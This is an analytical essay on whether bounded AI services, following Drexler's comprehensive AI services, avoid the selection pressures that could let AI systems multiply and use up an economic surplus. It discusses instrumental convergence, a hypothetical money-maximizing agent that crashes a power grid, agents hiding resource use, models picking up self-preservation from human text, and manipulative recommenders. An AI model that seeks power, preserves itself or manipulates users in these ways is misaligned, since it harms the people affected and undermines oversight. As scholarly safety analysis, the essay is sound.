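# Whether Task-Bounded AI Services Escape the Selection Pressure That Acts on Autonomous Agents

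## The abundance argument and the reply from bounded services

If AI comes to do most of the work that people now do, production could grow far faster than it ever has. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed economic models of this case in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They found a robust result that the growth rate rises dramatically once machines do all production, including the production of more machines, while wages may rise or fall. An economy's surplus is what it produces beyond the cost of keeping its producers running. The abundance argument holds that AI will make this surplus so large that everybody can be much better off and few will have reason to fight over shares.

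An opposing argument, much older than computers, holds that a surplus attracts new claimants until nothing is left. Because AI systems are programs and easy to copy, some writers fear that they will multiply until they have used up the wealth they create. Defenders of abundance answer that AI can be provided as services that each do a limited task and then stop, rather than as systems that multiply for their own sake. Their critics point out that the firms and products around those services still compete, and that rivals imitate the winners.

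### Malthus's case, and why software revives it

The English economist Thomas Malthus made the classic case in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He assumed that people need food and will go on having children, since he saw no progress "towards the extinction of the passion between the sexes" (quoted from the Modern History Sourcebook reprint). An unchecked population therefore grows by a constant multiple, while the food supply grows only by a constant amount. Malthus took 25 years as the doubling time. After 225 years, an unchecked population would have doubled nine times, to 512 times its original size, with ten times the original food. Hunger, disease and postponed marriages prevent this by holding the population to what the food will support.

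The exact ratios matter less than the feedback between output and numbers. Let Y be total output, N the number of units that live on it, and c the upkeep of one unit. N rises as long as Y/N is greater than c. If N rises faster than Y, Y/N falls, and N stops growing only when Y/N reaches c. This is a Malthusian dynamic. In a human population, a better harvest then supports more people at the old standard of living, even if no parent wants this outcome or knows about it.

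In the industrial countries the dynamic broke down during the nineteenth century. Output grew faster than population, and richer families later chose to have fewer children. Neither applies to software. Raising a person takes some twenty years, whereas copying a trained AI system to another machine can take minutes, and the copy has all the original's skills. Each running copy still needs hardware and electricity, as a person needs food.

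The economist Robin Hanson has worked out what this would mean for the wages of "ems", software emulations of human brains that work for a living. Once people can make computers for ems fast, he told Gizmodo, the wage in each type of job must fall to the cost of the hardware that runs one em, plus a share of the cost of training an em for that job, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for it. Each em's share of the training cost shrinks as the number of copies grows. If hardware is cheap, the wage falls far below what a human needs to survive. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument without brain emulations. If AI workers multiply much faster than factories and other physical capital, each extra worker has less to work with and adds less to output, and human wages crash.

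Both arguments are about wages. If pay falls to the cost of upkeep and the owners of hardware and land collect the rest, the economy still has a surplus, but workers get none of it. So the fear that AI will use up the surplus goes further than the fear of low pay.

### Services, agents, models and wrappers

The idea of AI as services comes largely from K. Eric Drexler, who proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI will take the form of "comprehensive AI services". LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. "Comprehensive" means that the range of services grows to cover any task a customer might bring, including developing new services. Together, the services can do what people expect of a single general intelligence, although no individual service is one.

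A **task-bounded service** does a specified task with limited time and resources, then stops. For example, a company sells customer-support software to online shops, and a buyer in Lisbon writes to a shop in Leeds, in Portuguese, that her kettle leaks. The software passes her message to a translation system, which is a task-bounded service because its job ends when it returns the English text.

The service runs on a **model**, a trained network whose fixed numbers, called weights, supply the service's capability. Other copies of the same weights may be translating contracts for a law firm at the same time. The software company in this example rents the model from someone else and writes a **wrapper** around it, which consists of a prompt specifying a polite tone, a glossary of the shop's product names, a store of the buyer's earlier messages, and code that retries when an answer comes back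 garbled. The company sells the model and wrapper together as a product.

Now suppose the company rewrites the wrapper but leaves the model's weights unchanged. It connects the model to the order records and the refund system, gives it the goal of keeping customers from leaving, and lets it run for weeks, choosing whom to write to and what to offer. The product is now an **autonomous agent**, a system that pursues goals over time and chooses its own steps with little or no human direction.

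Drexler uses "agent" more loosely than this. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said he would call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals and it plans and interacts with the world. A self-driving car is an agent by this definition, but each trip is a bounded task, so agents like it fit into his services economy. The distinction that matters for his argument is between systems that finish a job and systems whose goals have no end.

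### Paretotopia

Drexler's other contribution concerns how abundance affects people's motives. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asked what would happen to conflicts over resources if humanity suddenly expected to have a thousand times as much. He called the answer "Paretotopia", combining "utopia" with the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Paretotopia is the set of outcomes in which all parties gain greatly, so cooperation becomes the safer choice for everyone.

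Drexler makes the argument with diagrams, but it can also be made with numbers. Two parties start with half a unit of resources each. Suppose each values resources on a logarithmic scale, so that every doubling is worth the same, and a party that tries to seize 90% and fails returns to its starting position. The last column of the table gives the highest chance of failure at which the attempt is still at least as good as a peaceful even split.

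| Total resources | Even split, each party | Party that seizes 90% | Other party | Highest risk of failure worth running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units | 0.75 | 1.35 | 0.15 | about 59% |
| 1,000 units | 500 | 900 | 100 | about 8% |

In the talk, Drexler summarized the case against grabbing resources as "greed brings risk". With 50% growth, a successful grab leaves the other party with less than a third of what it had, and a gambler would try it at worse than even odds. With thousandfold growth, even the loser ends up 200 times richer than before, so the grab makes sense only if it is nearly sure to work. If a failed grab ends in a war that leaves both sides poorer than they started, the tolerable risk is even smaller.

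On a logarithmic scale, the step from half to nine tenths is worth exactly the same in both rows, but in the second row it is smaller relative to the gain from a peaceful split. Drexler's fuller essay of 2024, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argues that real preferences support his case more strongly than the logarithm does. A person who lives on $100,000 a year would care much more about doubling that income than about receiving $200 million a year instead of $100 million, although the model treats the two differences as equal. The essay adds that the argument depends on decision-makers facing one large step, because a long series of small ones would bring back the incentives of the first row. A taste for power over others remains a problem at any level of wealth, as does security between unequal parties.

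The argument also assumes a fixed number of claimants, which leaves it open to the Malthusian objection. A thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings. If the number of claimants also doubles ten times, each has what it had at the start, and the incentives of a fixed pie return. Anyone who relies on Paretotopia therefore needs a reason to think that AI systems will not become claimants that multiply.

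### The reply, step by step

Bounded services seem to offer that reason. Two more terms make the reply exact. A *drive* is a disposition of the system itself to seek an end, such as survival or more copies, across situations. *Selection* is the process by which inherited differences that aid survival or copying become more common in a population. The reply then runs:

1. A task-bounded service has no drive to reproduce or to gather resources.
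2. What has no such drive is not under selection for spreading.
3. Services stay task-bounded under competition.
4. Only things under selection for spreading turn a surplus into more of themselves until it is gone.

So an economy of services keeps its abundance.

Drexler provides most of the support for premise 1. He wrote in 2019 that Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating a given sentence, however much intelligence goes into the work. For a job of that size, gathering resources for the long term would itself waste resources. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his retrospective on two years of essays, adds that developers optimise models for task performance and not for persistence, whereas every animal descends from ancestors that persisted. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry similarly contrasts the "goals" of evolved creatures, which are drives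 that hold in every context and come with an urge to self-preservation, with the "goals" of digital systems, which are narrow targets that depend on context.

The same writers make claims close to premise 2, but not quite the same. Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, argued that AI systems will not develop instincts for self-preservation and selfishness unless people let them evolve through blind natural selection. This makes selection a condition for drives, whereas premise 2 makes a drive a condition for selection, so a reader could accept Boudry's claim and reject premise 2. Drexler's retrospective describes AI as facing "different selection pressures", which allows for some selection pressure.

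Premise 3 rests on a claim about what customers will buy. A comprehensive set of services already includes the service of building new ones, so Drexler sees very little incentive to build risky agents that transform themselves. He grants that the need for speed, in markets and on battlefields, can lead people to hand tactical control to AI systems. But he expects senior decision-makers to keep control of strategy, which moves more slowly.

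Premise 4 states Malthus's mechanism as a condition. A grain surplus disappears only if something uses it to support a larger population. If no process in the economy favours things that use extra output to create more consumers, that output stays available as wealth.

The conclusion follows from the four steps only if services are the only things selection can act on in such an economy, but an economy contains much else.

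### The objection from markets

Suppose three companies sell the support software, all using the same rented translation model. One bills by the message, and its wrapper happens to word replies in a way that makes buyers write back more often. Its revenue grows, it hires more sales staff, and more shops install its product. The other two companies study the product and copy its wording. Two employees leave and found a fourth company with nearly the same prompts. A few years later, most shops run software that prolongs conversations, while the translation service inside still turns Portuguese into English and stops. No part of the software had the goal of spreading, and perhaps no manager worked out why it sold so well.

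In its general form, the objection is that firms, products and wrappers vary and people copy the successful ones, so whatever features help them spread will become common, even though no service seeks this. Premise 1 can be true of the components while selection acts on what people build from them.

Drexler himself made many of the points behind this objection. He wrote that AI systems typically acquire resources by providing value through competitive services, or by theft and fraud, and that their best way to avoid being discarded is to be useful. He called such tendencies "tropisms", after plant movements such as growth toward light, and denied that they amount to a will, but the objection does not depend on their being one. He also expected human organisations that employ AI services to keep pursuing resources and their own survival. And he warned that evolutionary pressures can produce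 powerful agents from lesser cognitive systems, with no clear line between agents and non-agents to mark the change.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks goes further, arguing that the race between developers is already subjecting AI systems to natural selection. Boudry and his co-author Simon Friedrich replied that today's evolution of AI looks much more like the breeding of domestic animals, in which people decide which variants reproduce and favour the friendly and cooperative ones. They accept that selection takes place but dispute who controls it, so a defender of services can still use their reply if premise 2 is false.

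Even if the objection succeeds, it does not show that the surplus will disappear. Software that draws out conversations could spread to every shop in the world and leave the world as rich as before. Under premise 4, only things under selection for spreading use up a surplus, but not all of them necessarily do. To show that the surplus will be exhausted, a critic also has to show that the things that spread keep multiplying, or spending, until nothing remains above the cost of upkeep.

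Each premise needs different evidence. The next section tests premise 1 against how engineers build and train bounded services. The four sections after that examine premise 2, covering evolutionary theory on whether selection needs anything that wants to reproduce, what exactly a market selects, the record of simulated markets and real AI products, and the comparison with domestication. Premise 3 depends on whether buyers and competitors leave services bounded once a less bounded product would earn more. Premise 4 comes last because it is an economic question about when competition eliminates a surplus and when somebody gets to keep it.

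## What a task-bounded service is and what it does not seek

Part of premise 1 is true by definition, because a system that kept collecting servers after finishing its task would not be task-bounded. The rest is a claim about real products, and its truth depends on what keeps a system to its task and whether anything in how engineers build it leads it to seek more.

### What sets the bounds

Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. A system that acts only for its own ends does not provide a service.

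A task-bounded service works within limits on its task, time, resources and information. The task defines its purpose, where it may act and which side effects the client will accept. Self-driving software, for example, drives particular cars, usually on particular streets. A time limit ends the job, and the program can start the next one from the same saved state, with no memory of the last. A resource limit caps the computing power and money the job may use. Limiting information works because a system cannot use information it never received, in training or on the job, or pass it on to other systems.

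Drexler argues that optimising a system harder for a bounded task makes it less dangerous, provided that its score falls as it uses more computation. Many writers on AI risk assume that harder optimisation makes systems more dangerous. Just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, an efficient translator will contain no machinery for planning a car's route, because that machinery would use computation without improving the translation. Drexler says that well-optimised components would likewise have no spare capacity for thinking about world domination.

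This argument has held up poorly. In 2019 a translation system was usually a separate network trained to translate. Today a company can rent one general model that translates, writes code and plans routes with the same weights, so the pressure for efficiency has not removed the off-task abilities. Drexler also argued in the same report that a narrow job does not require narrow knowledge, and this has held up better. A good translator of chemistry textbooks needs to know chemistry, but still only turns one text into another.

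With a general model, however, most of the limits lie outside the network. The wrapper determines what the model receives, which tools it can use and when it stops. These limits are easy to set and remove. The support company in the earlier example turned its translator into an agent without changing the weights.

### How narrow services add up

Drexler takes the large firm as his model for combining services. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, but it does not need one person who has mastered all four. Its specialists trained in parallel and need to share only a little of what they know.

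He pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together, and each service as a tile that covers one region. The system locates each request in this space and passes it to the nearest suitable service. If no service covers that region, the request goes to the services that build services. Some single networks already divide their work in a similar way. In a Google translation system from 2017, a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. During training, the experts specialised in different points of grammar and meaning, although nobody had assigned them these specialities.

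The service that coordinates the others is the hardest to keep bounded. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) accepted that developers can train many services to be bounded and short-sighted. He doubted that this would work for a service that allocates other services on a large scale, because it would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to carry out and monitor plans of any length. He guessed that Drexler would build the coordinator from bounded services too, in which case their disagreement is about how well such an assembly would compete.

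Ngo also doubted that complex work divides so neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind and revise an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he did not see how a reading service could pass such an impression to an essay-writing service. General models have since avoided this difficulty by abandoning the division, so that one model reads the material and writes the essay in the same session.

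### Evolved organisms and engineered systems

Premise 1 also needs a reason why a capable system would lack the drives that every capable animal has. Drexler finds it in how the two come into being. The main contrasts in his account are these:

| | Evolved organism | Engineered AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new abilities | Gradual evolution | Research and development |
| Source of a new individual | Birth and growth | Downloading files |
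| Basis of learning | Its own experience | Data pooled from many sources |
| Measure of success | Reproductive fitness | Fitness for purpose |
| Continuous existence | Necessary | Optional |
| Acting in the world | Necessary | Optional |

He thinks that people making predictions about AI often assume, without saying so, that an advanced system will resemble an organism in that it will exist continuously as an individual, learn from its own experience and pursue goals in the world.

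Drexler's essay *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026) expands on his point that developers select for performance, not persistence. They choose parameter settings that do well on training tasks, network designs that learn efficiently, and datasets that produce the behaviour they want. A translation system that shuts down after every sentence scores as well as one that stays on, so this selection does not favour staying on in the way that natural selection favours gazelles that run from lions.

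Engineers can leave continuous existence out of a service, but they can also build it in. Boudry remarks that language models will sit idle forever if nobody asks them anything. That is true of a model by itself, but a wrapper that sends the model a new prompt after each answer can keep it working without further requests from a person.

Language models also learn from text by people who wanted to stay alive, get rich and win. *The Resource Frame* grants that models pick up these patterns and can act on them when the context brings them out. Drexler calls this "contingent agency" and traces it to imitation of human behaviour, reinforcement learning through interaction with an environment, designs that keep a goal in place over time, and the pursuit of profit by companies or AI systems. He contrasts it with the "foundational" drives of animals, which organise all their abilities, and expects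 contingent agency to be easier to correct through training, design and governance.

The distinction is reasonable, but it is a matter of degree. A drive, as defined earlier, operates across situations, so a model that tries to preserve itself only when playing a villain in a story does not have one. If it also did so in customer support, coding and bookkeeping, calling the behaviour contingent would not be very reassuring.

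### Drives that come from planning

A system could also acquire something like a survival drive by reasoning, without any competition among its ancestors. Drexler recalls an example the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave around 1990. A machine whose goal is to play the best possible game of chess could pursue it by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of *instrumental convergence* generalises the example. According to this thesis, agents with a wide range of final goals can better achieve them by staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A planner could work this out as soon as it starts running, so instrumental convergence is a reason to doubt premise 1 even where selection has had no time to act.

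Drexler's answer starts from a condition in Bostrom's own argument, that the final goals concern the future. To see why this matters, suppose that an agent must spend resources worth c to get a second computer, which then brings a benefit worth b per day for the T days left in the job. The computer is worth getting only if bT is greater than c. If the job is to translate a sentence and takes one second, b has to be more than 86,400 times c. If the goal has no end date and the agent values later benefits as much as earlier ones, the total from any lasting benefit eventually exceeds c, however large c is.

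A narrow subject is not enough to make a task bounded. Chess is a very narrow subject, but the task of playing the best possible game has no limit on effort. Playing against the clock on a fixed machine sets that limit.

Drexler also borrows Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Writers on AI risk usually cite it as a warning that a highly intelligent system might have terrible goals. Drexler points out that it applies equally to modest goals, such as translating one sentence.

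Other writers also treat the argument as conditional. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in separating the claim that power would be useful for many possible goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will pursue it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review the argument that advanced AI is likely to seek power dangerously, and this argument also depends on certain assumptions. *The Resource Frame* stresses one of them, that the system acts on final goals and does not merely reason about them when asked.

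### Tropisms: growth without a will

A whole economy of services might still behave as if it wanted to survive and grow. Drexler's tropisms, mentioned earlier, include a counterpart to each item on Bostrom's list. Self-driving cars avoid crashes and so preserve themselves. Security services protect programs against tampering. Many separate research projects make AI more intelligent, and competition improves the hardware. Services that sell well earn the money to pay for more computing. These tendencies come from local incentives and many limited jobs, and none of them requires a system with a plan for the whole economy.

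He compares this with a global ecosystem or the global economy. It would be a mistake to infer that the economy schemes, though speaking of its "will" may be a useful metaphor. He also rejects as circular the suggestion that a diffuse system would turn itself into a wilful agent to pursue these goals better, because it would already need a will to do so.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn of human extinction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their argument does not require AI to have real desires either. According to the review *Computers Don't Want* (2025), they argue that we can view advanced AI as if it had desires.

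A system that pursues growth and one that merely tends to grow can look alike from outside until somebody intervenes. Suppose a government doubles the price of electricity for data centres. An agent that has the goal of getting more computing power might look for another supplier or hide its consumption. A translation service that no longer covers its costs goes offline. The service itself does nothing to prevent this, though its owner may lobby or move abroad.

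A tropism may therefore be easier to govern than a drive, but it isn't necessarily weaker. A new data centre uses the same electricity whether one agent planned it or it resulted from sensible decisions by ten thousand separate purchasing departments. Under Premise 1, services have no drive to gather resources, but an economy made of them may still tend to gather resources. For the surplus, that tendency matters more than whether any service has a drive.

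### Four cases

The program that translated the leaking-kettle message in the earlier example is an easy case of a task-bounded service. Its job covers one message and takes about a second, and it keeps no memory afterward. The buyer and the shop want a text they can understand, and the software company wants revenue. The program gains nothing by running longer. If the company charged by the word, it would have a motive to tune the program toward wordy translations, but that motive would still be the company's and not the program's.

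Suppose a laboratory uses an AI service to design a protein that binds to a snake toxin. Drexler's general scheme for engineering design fits this job well. One component discusses the request in ordinary language, and another turns it into specifications, such as how tightly the protein must bind. A third generates, simulates and scores candidates. A library stores useful designs for later jobs.

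He admits that such a system matches the classic picture of a dangerous AI, since it models the outside world, makes plans and talks to people. But no component has the task of improving itself or of steering the world. The laboratory wants a working protein, while the search selects for a high score. The search can therefore find sequences that score well by exploiting errors in the simulation but don't work, though this is a product fault and doesn't involve the system seeking resources. The wording of the order matters more, because "the best of 10,000 candidates by Friday" is a bounded task, while "the best binder there is" is unbounded, the same defect as in Minsky's chess goal.

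A school district gives an agent 30 days and $60,000 to buy 400 used laptops. While the job lasts, the agent pursues the purchase and whatever helps to complete it, such as staying switched on, opening more buyer accounts, or running several copies of itself to negotiate in parallel. The instrumental subgoals Bostrom describes therefore arise during the job, but they lose their value on day 30.

How well the bounds hold depends on who enforces them. A payment card with a $60,000 limit is a bound, whereas the prompt line "spend no more than $60,000" is an instruction that the agent could misread or find a way around. Renewal can also weaken the time limit. If the district hires the agent again every month and each run starts with the notes from the last, the series may come to resemble one task with no end. This is more likely if the developer scores each run partly on whether the customer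 renews, because preparing for the next month can then raise the score.

Drexler wrote that linked services might develop risky agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and that the conditions for avoiding it needed further study by both system designers and people who study agents. People might also deliberately build agents with open-ended goals. He thought "money-maximizers" would present especially difficult problems. In one of his examples, somebody gives a learning system full internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. The system could bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid.

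A video site's recommender picks ten videos whenever a viewer opens the page. Each job takes a fraction of a second and uses only the viewer's history and the catalogue. The company wants more viewing time because advertisers pay for it, so its engineers keep whichever settings lengthen viewing. A viewer who wanted something to watch for twenty minutes may still be watching at midnight, even though the program has stayed within its limits and does not seek to keep anyone watching. *The Resource Frame* describes such systems as doing what people selected them to do.

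Drexler proposes a remedy for a related problem, AI advisers that manipulate their clients. If developers score advice by its results, they reward persuasion as well as quality. Suppose plan A is worth 10 to the client, who has a 30% chance of accepting it, and plan B is worth 4 and has a 90% chance. B then has the higher expected result, 3.6 against 3. Drexler would have developers score each plan as if the client had accepted it. A then scores 10 and B scores 4, and persuasiveness doesn't raise either score. This would help little with the recommender, because the viewer's acceptance is itself the result the company wants.

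Drexler conceded that competition could defeat the remedy even for advisers. If developers compete and success is measured by demand, they have an incentive to build systems whose messages are appealing but often harmful. He noted in 2019 that people were already using AI to make games more addictive, build comfortable filter bubbles and tune messages for appeal with no regard for truth. He wrote that more advanced systems would have enormous scope "to please the people they harm", and he thought the resulting questions of values and policy might be intractable.

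### How much of premise 1 survives

Premise 1 holds for the translator and for the protein service with a deadline. Their training does not reward persistence, and extra resources would not benefit them after the job ends. The month-long agent has no lasting drive either, as long as its bounds are enforced from outside and each run ends. The premise becomes doubtful when a product carries its goals and memory from one job to the next, or when its model has learned from human text to protect itself in many settings.

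*The Resource Frame* sets a lower standard of proof than the reply from bounded services needs. Drexler argues there that his opponents must show that dangerous autonomy emerges in every sufficiently capable AI, while he only has to show that some designs avoid it. That is fair if the question is whether people *can* build capable AI without dangerous autonomy. But for an economy to keep its surplus because its services are bounded, most of the services people buy and run must be bounded. Drexler's view that competition gives little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI bears on whether most will be, but it belongs to premise 3.

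The recommender raises another problem for the reply, because rival sites have strong reasons to copy it even though it fully satisfies premise 1.

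## Whether selection needs anything that wants to reproduce

According to premise 2, a thing with no drive to reproduce is not under selection for spreading. The video recommender looks like a counterexample, since it seeks nothing and yet its settings become common if rival sites copy them. A defender of the premise would have to show that this copying is not selection, and whether it is depends on what biologists mean by the word.

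### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and this success is heritable. The population evolves while all three hold.

Lewontin pointed out that selection can act whether inheritance runs through genes, other material in the cell or culture, as long as offspring resemble their parents. A variant can succeed for any reason. Selection also doesn't require a shortage of resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster than the other. So evidence that selection acts on AI products would not by itself be evidence of a Malthusian dynamic.

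A small formula makes the conditions easier to see. Suppose that a share p of some population belongs to variant 1, that each member of variant 1 leaves w₁ copies on average and each other member w₂, and that copies take after their originals. In one round of copying, the share of variant 1 changes by

Δp = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₂) / w

where w is the average number of copies across the whole population. The factor p(1 − p) measures variation and is zero when all members are alike. The factor w₁ − w₂ is the difference in success. Inheritance enters through the assumption that copies take after originals. If variant 1 starts at 10% and leaves 1.2 copies for every 1.0 that the others leave, it reaches half the population in about twelve rounds. The formula has no term for what either variant wants, and w₁ may be high because of effort, luck or somebody else's habits.

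Lewontin's simplest example is a test-tube experiment by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues. They mixed strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with an enzyme that copies RNA, and occasional copying errors produced mutants. When a substance that interferes with copying was present, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. At those rates, a mutant that starts out as numerous as the original outnumbers it by about 42,000 to one after an hour. Without the substance, both doubled every minute and neither gained on the other. Selection favored the mutant in the first case even though a strand of RNA has no drives and cannot copy itself without the enzyme.

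### Replicators and interactors

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" in 1976 as a more general term than "gene". He later defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*, 2001). Replicators do well if they last and yield many accurate copies. Dawkins called the bodies that carry replicators "vehicles".

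Biologists were then arguing over what the "unit" of selection is. Dawkins thought it had to be the gene, because an animal's body dies and only its genes pass on largely intact. Stephen Jay Gould thought it had to be the whole organism, because selection cannot act directly on a single gene. *The Replicator in Retrospect* (Godfrey-Smith, 2000) recounts how the philosopher David Hull did much to clear this up by separating two roles. A **replicator** is anything whose structure passes into copies, whether or not it makes them itself. An **interactor** is the thing that interacts with the environment, and its success or failure determines which replicators multiply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* adds, following Hull, that an interactor has to interact with its environment as a cohesive whole. In moths, the genes are replicators and the moth is the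 interactor.

Other molecules in the cell copy genes, using the old genes as a model. Lewontin therefore objected that genes can no more make themselves than they can make a protein. The word "replicator" suggests something that copies itself, and Dawkins often wrote as if genes did. Godfrey-Smith accepts Lewontin's point and remarks that "replicatee" would often be the better word. He defines Y as a replicate of X if the two are similar and X helped to produce Y in a way that accounts for the similarity. A photocopy is a replicate of the original page under this definition, even though the machine does the copying.

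Wheat, viruses and chain letters all spread by means of others:

| | Wheat | Virus | Chain letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Genes in the grain | Viral RNA or DNA | The wording |
| Interactor | The plant in the field | The virus particle | The letter in a reader's hands |
| Who or what helps it multiply | Farmers who sow the grain | The infected cell | Readers who send copies |
| A feature that helps it spread | Ears that hold their grain until harvest | A coat that sticks to common cells | A threat of bad luck |

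Wild grasses scatter their seed. Early farmers, who wanted bread, gathered more grain from plants that held on to their seed, and sowed some of it. Plants that depended on farmers to spread their seed therefore became common. A virus depends on others even more than domesticated wheat does. A retrovirus's sequence is copied from RNA into DNA and back, and the host cell builds a new coat each time, so the new virus need not contain any material from the old one. Software also depends on others to copy it, and a new copy need not contain any material from the original.

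The chain letter comes closest to a commercial product, because readers decide whether to copy it. Suppose two versions start with 1,000 copies each, and one reader in ten obeys. Those who obey the first version make twelve copies and those who obey the second make eight, so each letter leads on average to 1.2 or 0.8 new ones. After twenty rounds there are about 38,000 letters of the first kind and about a dozen of the second, even though the letters have no desires and the readers only wanted to avoid bad luck.

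Hull's distinction also explains how a task-bounded service can be under selection even though it stops, which answers one argument for premise 2. Interactors often stop, and an adult mayfly may live for only a day. The translation program's run ends when it has turned the kettle message into English, but whether that run pleased the shop affects how many other shops install the same files.

### Butler's clover

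The objection to premise 2 dates back at least to 1872, when the English novelist Samuel Butler published *Erewhon*, a satire about a country that has destroyed its machines. A scholar persuaded the country to do this by arguing that machines would evolve beyond their makers. Some people tell him that this is impossible because machines have no reproductive system. He replies that nobody says red clover lacks one, though it cannot reproduce unless a bumblebee visits it. "The humble bee is a part of the reproductive system of the clover", he says, and he asks why people should not be part of the reproductive system of machines. He adds that each of us grew from tiny cells that acted according to their own nature, with no regard for what we might think about it.

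The scholar admits the difficulty that machines which make machines do not make their own kind. No thimble, for example, ever made a thimble. He says nature offers plenty of analogies for this. Hull's distinction gives a plainer answer, because the replicator can be the thimble's design. If a manufacturer copies the thimble that sells best, that thimble helped produce the new ones and accounts for their shape.

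Another weakness of the comparison with clover is that people can redesign a machine or refuse on principle to make more of it, while bees can do neither with the clover they pollinate. People can therefore influence which machines multiply, as breeders do with dogs, but the machines are still subject to selection.

### Selection without reproduction

A defender could still object that services do not reproduce even with help, because each job starts from the same saved file and no run is the parent of another. On the standard view, inheritance requires parents and offspring, and without inheritance there is at most a weak kind of selection. Several biologists and philosophers have disputed this view.

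The simplest alternative is that some things last longer than others. Suppose that 1,000 shops subscribe to two kinds of support software, 500 to each. No new shops sign up, and each month 5% of the first kind's subscribers and 10% of the second's cancel. After two years, about 146 shops use the first kind and 40 use the second. Without gaining a customer, the first kind has gone from half of the market to nearly four fifths.

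In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle (2025) argues that differential persistence of this sort should count as natural selection. He is defending James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings keep the Earth habitable through feedback, as a body regulates its temperature. Most Darwinians rejected it because there is only one Gaia and it has no offspring. Doolittle replies that selection is just an increase in the frequency of the selected types, which can also happen when other types are lost. All known life descends from one ancestral cell, whose competitors' lines died out. He thinks the cell's descendants survived partly because of properties they had as a group, such as the ability to exchange genes.

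Bourrat, in *From survivors to replicators* (2014), used simple computer models to show that selection can occur among things with neither reproduction nor heredity, and that both can later evolve from this beginning. Charbonneau, in *Populations without Reproduction* (2014), went further. He argued that reproduction matters only because it supplies a population with new members and provides "memory", meaning that the population retains changes in its make-up. Reproduction is therefore unnecessary if something else has both effects.

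*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, Kulish and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulation. The environment randomly produces two types of unit, A and B. Units don't make other units, but each A leaves a lasting change in its surroundings that makes the environment more likely to produce further A's. The researchers call this niche construction, and the standard example is a beaver's dam, which also benefits later beavers. At regular intervals the program destroys every A and B, so only the altered environment passes to the next batch. According to the paper, the units have no goals or purposes.

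In the first runs, the environment initially produced B's at twice the rate of A's, and only A's altered it. With unlimited resources, A's made up 83% of the population after two extinctions. When B's could also alter the environment, but only half as effectively, they were more common at first. If resources were also limited, A's took more than a dozen extinctions to reach a similar share. Another set of runs gave B's a longer life, 20 time steps against 10 for A's. A's still became the more common type if only they altered the environment, but if both did and A's were twice as good at it, the two types ended up about equally common. In the last set, A's started in one of 100 linked compartments and had a 1% chance of drifting to a neighbouring compartment at each extinction. After 35 extinctions, they had taken over almost the whole grid.

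Nobody could pick out the parent of a particular A, because every A that had existed in the compartment contributed a little. Doolittle quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that "if there are too many parents there are no parents at all." The altered environment does the job of inheritance instead, but this doesn't help premise 2, because one type still displaces the other even though the units have no drive.

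Bounded services resemble these units in that every run ends. Suppose a shop cancels all its software each January and buys replacements. Its product glossary, archive of corrected replies and staff habits all fit last year's system, which makes the shop more likely to buy the same kind again. Papale and colleagues mention corporations among the things that might evolve in this way, but they did not test this. Their model has no mutation and only two types, so it shows that selection can sort existing variants without reproduction, but not that anything new or complicated would develop.

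Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, argue this last point against Charbonneau and Papale's earlier work. They accept that things which never reproduce can undergo weak selection by outlasting one another, but deny, at least for biology, that adaptations as complex as the human eye can accumulate without lines of parents and offspring. Persistence alone cannot maintain a population's numbers, so the population would die out before anything complex evolved. The same problem appears in the subscription example, where fewer than 200 shops still subscribe after two years and the software is no better at keeping them than it was at the start.

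This is a serious objection to relying on persistence alone, but it does little to help a defender of premise 2. Zhang and Li leave open whether cultural evolution needs lineages, and software has them anyway, since each version usually starts from the one before. Their treatment of prions even makes it easier to find lineages in software. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes normal proteins misfold in the same way. Charbonneau had offered prions as a case without parents, because an old prion contributes no material to a new one. Zhang and Li answer that passing on its shape is enough to make the old prion a parent. By that standard, a product is also a parent when a rival copies its design.

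### Why exact copies do not evolve

Lewontin's conditions also support a better argument for the defender of services than premise 2. If everything in a population is identical, p(1 − p) is zero, and no difference in success can change the population's make-up. Suppose a company runs a million copies of one frozen model, whose weights no longer change. Some copies translate letters and others write advertisements, and the company shuts down every copy that loses money. The survivors have the same weights as the copies it shut down, so selection had no variation to act on at that level.

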